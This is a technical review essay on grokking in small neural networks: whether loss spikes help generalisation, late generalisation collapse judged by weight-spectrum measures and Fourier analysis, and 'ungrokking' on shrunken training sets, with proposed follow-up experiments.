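The idea that loss spikes help networks grok goes back to Thilak and colleagues, who worked without weight decay. According to Notsawo and colleagues, that work found that grokking happened almost only at the onset of slingshots and did not occur without them. Notsawo and colleagues found a related pattern in networks trained with AdamW. They varied the learning rate and weight decay, then mapped how strongly training loss oscillated over the first 400 steps and how accurate the network was on held-out data after 10,000 steps. The two maps looked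 similar, so they proposed using early oscillations to predict grokking without a full training run.

The result from Notsawo and colleagues concerns oscillations at the very beginning of training, before the network has learned a rule that it could lose. In their example of a network that grokked, memorisation was complete within 300 steps, while generalisation took about 7,000. The learning rate and weight decay also influence both oscillation and generalisation, so these settings could cause both effects. Notsawo and colleagues observed that larger learning rates could increase the oscillations without leading to grokking.

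Itin (2026), in *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability*, tested the idea by damping the spikes. He trained Nanda and colleagues' one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113 for 50,000 steps, with and without weight decay. Besides the standard optimiser, he used four modified versions that limit large steps:

- Clipping scales the gradient down whenever its length exceeds 1.
- VRAdam shortens the steps when the running average of the gradient is large across the whole network.
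- The cubic map multiplies each layer's step by 2/(1 + √(1 + 4z)), where z is the size of that layer's average gradient relative to a reference value. At z = 2, it halves the step. Itin used two reference values, of which k = 1 damps more strongly than k = 4.

Each cell below lists the results for the same three random seeds. The largest training loss is measured from 1,000 steps after memorisation to the end of the run.

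| Method | Steps to grok, with weight decay | Largest training loss, with weight decay | Largest training loss, without weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20,400 / 14,600 / 14,500 | 0.71 / 0.21 / 0.57 | 2.62 / 5.43 / 4.16 |
| Clipping | 21,900 / 14,200 / 18,400 | 0.14 / 0.04 / 0.15 | 0.24 / 1.62 / 0.15 |
| VRAdam | 19,900 / 12,700 / 15,500 | 0.45 / 0.05 / 0.61 | 1.72 / 22 / 4.77 |
| Cubic map, k = 1 | 21,100 / 11,400 / 15,600 | 0.04 / 0.23 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 546 / 0.12 |
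| Cubic map, k = 4 | 18,000 / 12,600 / 13,100 | 0.37 / 0.02 / 0.33 | 190 / 6.47 / 58 |

All 15 runs with weight decay grokked. Clipping and the stronger cubic map cut the median peak to about a quarter of the standard value but had no significant effect on the time to grok. In four of the 15 runs, the recorded loss never exceeded 0.05 in this period. A wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, so these networks got more than 92% of their training pairs right at every recorded step. Large spikes therefore do not seem necessary for grokking with weight decay. However, Itin logged the loss only every 20 steps, so the log may have missed shorter spikes.

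With only three seeds, the experiment could easily have missed a real delay caused by the spikes. In a seed-by-seed comparison, clipping delayed grokking by about 1,700 steps on average, with a 95% interval from roughly 3,700 steps earlier to 7,000 steps later. The weaker cubic map gives slight evidence that spikes do set the rule back, since it lowered the peak and brought grokking forward on all three seeds. But if the map had no effect, grokking would still come earlier on all three seeds one time in eight, and the methods that damped the spikes most did not show the same benefit.

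Itin also found that, across the 15 runs, those with larger spikes before grokking tended to grok later (rank correlation 0.50, p = 0.06). He points out that this is partly automatic, because a longer wait gives more time for a large spike to occur. The p-value also assumes that the runs are independent, but the five methods shared three seeds, and seed 0 was the slowest with every method. The runs therefore provide less information than 15 independent ones would. When he included spikes after grokking, the correlation fell to 0.22 (p = 0.43).

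The runs without weight decay had the largest spikes, including one that reached a loss of 546, but none of them grokked. Large spikes are therefore not enough to produce grokking within 50,000 steps. Held-out accuracy in these runs was at most 27%, and with 30% of the table in the training set, memorised mirror images alone could produce that accuracy.

This doesn't contradict the division run, in which accuracy rose with each spike. Liu and colleagues trained a deeper network on a larger share of the table, and it needed up to ten times as many steps. The spikes may also have had different causes. Liu and colleagues note that Nanda and colleagues had difficulty observing slingshots in shallow networks and found that lower precision made them worse. Itin used a one-layer network and float32 throughout, so his experiment doesn't show whether the spikes came from rounding or another kind of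 instability.

Spikes may help mainly when a network is stuck, which would reconcile the results. Without weight decay, a slingshot can restart learning that rounding has halted. With weight decay, the network usually keeps learning anyway, so a spike helps less. The follow-up runs in *Minor interpretability exploration #1* fit this account. With AdamW, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005 removed the spikes, and the network converged faster.

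The researcher also tried plain gradient descent, lowering the learning rate slightly each time the training loss rose. The network converged, though untidily. Larger cuts reduced the number of spikes, but the network then no longer converged, perhaps because the learning rate became too small. If the rate halves with every rise in the loss, 20 rises reduce it to less than a millionth of its original value. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the network needed the spikes.

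## When generalisation is lost for longer

A grokked network can get slowly worse on held-out examples, over thousands or millions of steps, while it still answers its training examples correctly. Unlike a loss spike, this decline doesn't show in the training loss, so detecting it requires held-out data. Researchers have seen it happen both when they kept training on the same data for a very long time and when they removed most of the training data.

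### Two networks that stopped generalising

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a network with three layers of weights on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, using AdamW without weight decay. The network had fitted its training images by about step 100,000. Its accuracy on new images peaked around step 1 million and then fell to about 50%, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. Prakash and Martin call this collapse "anti-grokking", a term that Tian and colleagues use differently, for runs that never grok.

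*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (February 2026) extended this work to a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The transformer's held-out accuracy averaged 97% while it generalised and 68% after the collapse. Both networks still did much better than chance, which is 10% for digits and below 1% for addition, so neither had completely lost its ability to generalise, although the abstract describes both as falling "back to chance".

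A follow-up from May 2026, *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, found the same pattern in a larger GPT-2-style transformer. That model learned facts from an invented knowledge graph and had to combine pairs of them to answer new questions.

The rounding error behind slingshots is unlikely to have caused the collapse in the digit network, which used float64 and a squared-error loss without softmax. But the network's weights could still move a long way while barely raising the training loss, because Adam's steps don't shrink in proportion to the gradient. The most extreme first-layer weight that Prakash and Martin report after the collapse is −14.8. At their learning rate of 0.0005, a weight could move from zero to that value in about 30,000 full-sized steps, or 0.3% of the run.

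### The two weight-spectrum measures

Prakash and Martin wanted to detect the collapse from the weights alone, without any data. Both of their measures use eigenvalues. For a layer with weight matrix W, which has N rows and M columns (N being the larger), they compute

X = WᵀW/N

Each of the M eigenvalues of X describes how strongly the layer stretches its input along one direction.

The first measure is a power-law exponent, α. They fit a power law to the largest eigenvalues, in which the density of eigenvalues of size λ is proportional to λ^(−α). Very large eigenvalues are more common when α is smaller. The number of eigenvalues above 10λ is a tenth of the number above λ if α is 2, but only a thousandth if α is 4. According to the theory they use, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, layers are close to random when α is above 5 or 6, generalise best when it is 2 and are overfitted when it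 is below 2.

The second measure is the number of "correlation traps". To count them:

1. Shuffle all the weights in the layer, so that each lands in a random position.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix.
3. Compare them with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes large matrices of independent random numbers. If the numbers have standard deviation σ, this distribution ends at σ²(1 + √(M/N))².
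4. Count the eigenvalues that lie clearly beyond that edge. Each one is a trap.

Shuffling destroys any pattern in how the weights are arranged, so a trap must come from the weights' values. In a layer of 200 by 200 weights, the edge is at 4σ², and a single weight larger than about 28σ produces an eigenvalue beyond it. Shifting all the weights so that their average is a tenth of a standard deviation from zero also does this, raising the largest eigenvalue to about 4.5σ².

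### Checking the exponents

| Measure | Before grokking | Peak generalisation | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent, digits, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Exponent, digits, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Exponent, digits, average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Exponent, addition, average of eight layers | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Traps, digits, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Traps, digits, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
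| Traps, addition, average of eight layers | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports an average exponent near 2 at peak generalisation for both networks, but the digit network's average at that point was 2.9 ± 0.2. It reached 2 only later, around the time that traps appeared and accuracy declined. Prakash and Martin attribute the delay to the small training set. They may be right, but a value of 2 still did not mark this network's best checkpoint.

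The transformer's average of 2.02 matches the prediction, but its layers ranged from 1.56 to 2.86. Four of the eight were below 2, which counts as overfitting under the theory, even though the network got 97% of new sums right at the time.

After the collapse, the exponent fell in the digit network and rose in the transformer, where the value after the collapse (3.9) is hard to tell from the one before grokking (4.1). Prakash and Martin say traps may have made the transformer's late exponents unreliable. They rely mainly on the trap count, which was zero in every layer before the collapse and above zero in every layer after it.

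They also repeated the digit experiment with a weight decay of 0.01. Each step then shrank every weight by five millionths of its value, so a weight would halve in about 139,000 steps without gradients to restore it. This decay is much weaker than that in Nanda and colleagues' networks, but it had a large effect over 10 million steps. Accuracy on new images dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed close to that peak.

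This run also had traps, two in the first layer and one in the second. The second layer had one trap whether accuracy collapsed or barely changed, so a trap by itself is a poor sign of collapse, although the run with more traps in the first layer did lose more accuracy. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* therefore distinguishes harmful traps from benign ones.

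Weight spectra also keep changing in networks that still generalise. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of directions it uses, in small modular-arithmetic networks. In one network that had fully generalised, the effective rank fell from about 48 at grokking to about 12 after much more training. A collapsed network is therefore best compared with one that has trained for equally long and still generalises, because a comparison with its own peak mixes damage with the normal effects of further training.

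### Why the measures can't show whether the rule remains

Randomly reassigning the 113 embedding vectors of a grokked addition network to different numbers leaves it unable to add. The exponent stays the same, because reordering the rows of a matrix doesn't change its eigenvalues. The list of weights is also unchanged, so the trap count can differ only because of randomness in the shuffle used to count traps.

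Adding the same constant to every weight in the readout doesn't change the model's answers or probabilities, because softmax cancels the effect. But a large enough constant creates a trap by moving the average weight away from zero.

These measures can therefore stay constant while the rule is destroyed, and change while it's intact. They may still be useful as a warning. In all three of Prakash and Martin's set-ups, traps appeared around the time that held-out accuracy began to fall, so someone with the weights but no data could treat the appearance of traps as a reason to test a model further.

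Prakash and Martin also examined the digit network's first layer. At peak generalisation, its strongest input pattern was a smooth ring. After the collapse, it resembled the digit 8. They conclude that the network had memorised particular training images and that traps caused its errors. The patterns fit this explanation, but they come from the same checkpoints as the errors, so they show only that the 8-like pattern and the errors occurred together. Removing that pattern and measuring accuracy again would test whether it caused the errors.

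### What was left in the addition network

An appendix to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* contains better evidence about the rule, because it measures Fourier frequencies at one checkpoint from each phase. The same three frequencies, 6, 16 and 49, were the strongest in the embedding and the readout throughout. (The appendix lists six, but frequencies k and 113 − k describe the same wave.)

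It also measures how strongly the logits follow the rule. For every offset Δ, it averages the logit of the answer a + b + Δ over all input pairs (a, b). In a network that uses the Fourier algorithm, this average is a sum of cosines in Δ, and each cosine's height measures how much its frequency contributes. The last three rows below give those heights relative to their values at peak generalisation.

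| Measure | Before grokking | Peak generalisation | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 13% | 100% | 60% |
| Share of embedding power at the three frequencies | 28% | 89% | 12% |
| Share of readout power at the three frequencies | 28% | 100% | 14% |
| Frequency 49 in the logits | 0.7 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Frequency 16 in the logits | 0.9 | 1 | 12.1 |
| Frequency 6 in the logits | 0.1 | 1 | 15.7 |

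The three waves' share of the embedding's power could have fallen from 89% to 12% without severe damage to the waves, because a share also falls when the rest of the embedding grows. If the waves had kept their size, the total power would only have had to grow about sevenfold. Weights elsewhere in the network did grow a lot. In the attention layer, the variance of the keys along their strongest direction rose between 43-fold and 94-fold, depending on the attention head.

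The three waves were also still stronger than the others. They still held 12% of the embedding's power, whereas three frequencies chosen in advance would hold about 5% in a random embedding. If the ranking after the collapse had been random, the chance of the same three ranking highest would have been one in 27,720. An unrelated solution is therefore very unlikely to have replaced the original one.

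The logits are the strongest sign that the rule survived, since the rule's waves in them were 7 to 16 times as high after the collapse as at the peak. Some of this growth could come from memorisation, because the averages include training pairs. A large logit for each memorised answer raises the average at Δ = 0, which adds equally to every frequency. But this can't add more than the height of the wave at frequency 6, or some of the other 53 frequencies would have ranked above it. If we subtract the most that memorisation could have added, the wave at frequency 49 is still about 4.5 times as high as at the peak.

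Prakash and Martin interpret the transformer's collapse as "catastrophic forgetting". Their measurements fit better with the rule surviving, at least in part, while something else in the logits grew even faster and overrode it on many new pairs. They also found that attention still treated the two numbers being added alike, as it had at the peak but not before grokking. Their description of the keys as "tightly supported" on the rule's frequencies is less convincing, because those frequencies held only 14% of the keys' power, down from 89%.

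None of this proves that the network retained the solution. An average over all pairs could be high because the waves remained strong on training pairs, even if they had failed on most held-out pairs. The evidence also comes from a single checkpoint, and there is no baseline from a network that never learned the rule.

### Tests that would settle it

The decisive test that needs the least work is to keep only frequencies 6, 16 and 49 in the collapsed transformer's logits, estimate the waves from held-out pairs and measure held-out accuracy. If accuracy returned from 60% to nearly 100%, and the same procedure failed on a network that had only memorised, this would show that the transformer had kept the rule throughout the collapse. Refitting the readout on frozen features would check this without assuming any frequencies.

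The refit would also work for the digit network, but it would need a stricter baseline. Even a linear readout of raw pixels can classify many digits correctly, so the refit would have to score higher than the same procedure applied to an untrained network and to a checkpoint from before grokking.

An ablation could then show what was overriding the rule. A trap is an eigenvalue of the shuffled matrix, so it can't be deleted directly. Instead, the researcher could reset the few largest weights in each layer to their values at peak generalisation, or remove the strongest directions that have appeared since the peak. If these parts were masking the rule, held-out accuracy should recover, and it should recover much less when the researcher does the same to random parts of equal size.

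Finally, one could fork the collapsed checkpoint and switch weight decay on. If the rule needs smaller weights than whatever is overriding it, weight decay should remove the interference first, and the network should recover much sooner than controls that have only memorised and have a similar weight norm. The existing digit run used weight decay from the start, so it only tested whether a collapse can be prevented.

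*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports none of these tests, and nobody seems to have published a refit or fork of a collapsed network. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* proposes an ablation that feeds random inputs to the model and measures how much its outputs change. This can identify traps that influence the outputs, but checking whether the model gives the right answers again requires held-out examples.

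### Why less data can favour memorising

In 2023, Varma and colleagues produced a different kind of lasting loss of generalisation by shrinking the training set. They had predicted it from their theory of efficiency, in which weight decay favours whichever solution produces large logits from small weights.

A memorising solution has to store every training example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. The general rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Memorising should therefore need smaller weights than the rule when there are very few examples, and larger weights when there are many. Varma and colleagues call the dataset size at which the two are equally efficient the critical dataset size.

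Varma and colleagues tested the argument by training networks that contained only one kind of solution. To get pure memorisation, they gave the training pairs random answers. To get the rule alone, they trained on large datasets and checked that the Fourier algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. As predicted, memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits when the dataset was larger, while dataset size did not affect the weights that networks with the rule needed. Rohin Shah, a co-author, later told the company Arize AI in written answers that these results put the critical size at roughly 500 to 1,000 pairs, out of 12,769.

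Near that size, a network can stop partway. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with middling held-out accuracy. Another run, on 1,532 pairs, stayed at about 55% accuracy for ten million epochs and then rose to 100% as the weight norm suddenly dropped. Its held-out loss went up again around epoch 32 million, and Varma and colleagues wrote that they did not know why.

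That late rise could be the start of a collapse, a few new but very confident errors, or a change in the size of the logits. No one seems to have followed it up. It deserves attention because Varma and colleagues normally trained with strong weight decay, whereas the clearest late collapse, in the digit network, happened without any.

Shah said in the same answers that the sharp spikes in held-out accuracy in their best example of partial generalisation probably came from a bug in the plotting code. The spikes may therefore not show a rule that kept disappearing and returning. Training loss in that run also fluctuated. Shah had no specific explanation for this, but suggested that noise might make training switch between two solutions of similar efficiency. His correction covered only the accuracy spikes, so the late rise in held-out loss remains unexplained.

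### Ungrokking

If a grokked network continues training on a dataset smaller than the critical size, memorising becomes more efficient than generalising. Varma and colleagues predicted that the network would then return to memorising, which they called "ungrokking". Networks usually forget when they train on something new, but here they only removed examples.

They started from networks that had trained on the full addition table and continued on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, with seven sizes and ten seeds for each. On small subsets, held-out accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The change from high to low accuracy was sharp, and it came at nearly the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay. Several other arithmetic tasks gave similar results. (The starting networks had already seen every pair, so the "held-out" pairs were new only to the second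 stage of training.)

This differs from late collapse, in which the training set never changed. Prakash and Martin argue that efficiency can't explain the collapse of their digit network, because the theory depends on weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent mildly favours efficient solutions even without weight decay. But if the rule was the more efficient solution, this tendency should have preserved it, so it doesn't explain the collapse either.

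Ungrokking seems to weaken the rule gradually. Varma and colleagues split the final networks' logits into a Fourier part and a remainder, and found that the remainder's share grew smoothly as the subset got smaller. Networks trained on intermediate-sized subsets ended with middling accuracy, which suggests that the rule was partly damaged. The split is less reliable for small subsets because memorised answers leak into the Fourier part, as they can with restricted loss. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their measure tends to overestimate the rule's contribution.

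Networks that had already grokked the rule kept an accuracy of about 70% when trained on 800 to 1,000 pairs, whereas a network that began from random weights needed around 2,000 pairs to reach that accuracy. The previously grokked networks also ended with a lower training loss than those started from random weights. Something from the earlier solution therefore lasted through the second stage, at least on subsets of intermediate size.

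It is not yet known whether a network has lost the rule once its accuracy has fallen to zero. One could retrain an ungrokked network on the full training set, do the same with a network that had only ever memorised the same small subset, and compare how long each takes to generalise. If the ungrokked network reliably generalised first, at a similar weight norm, some of what it had learned must have survived. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published.
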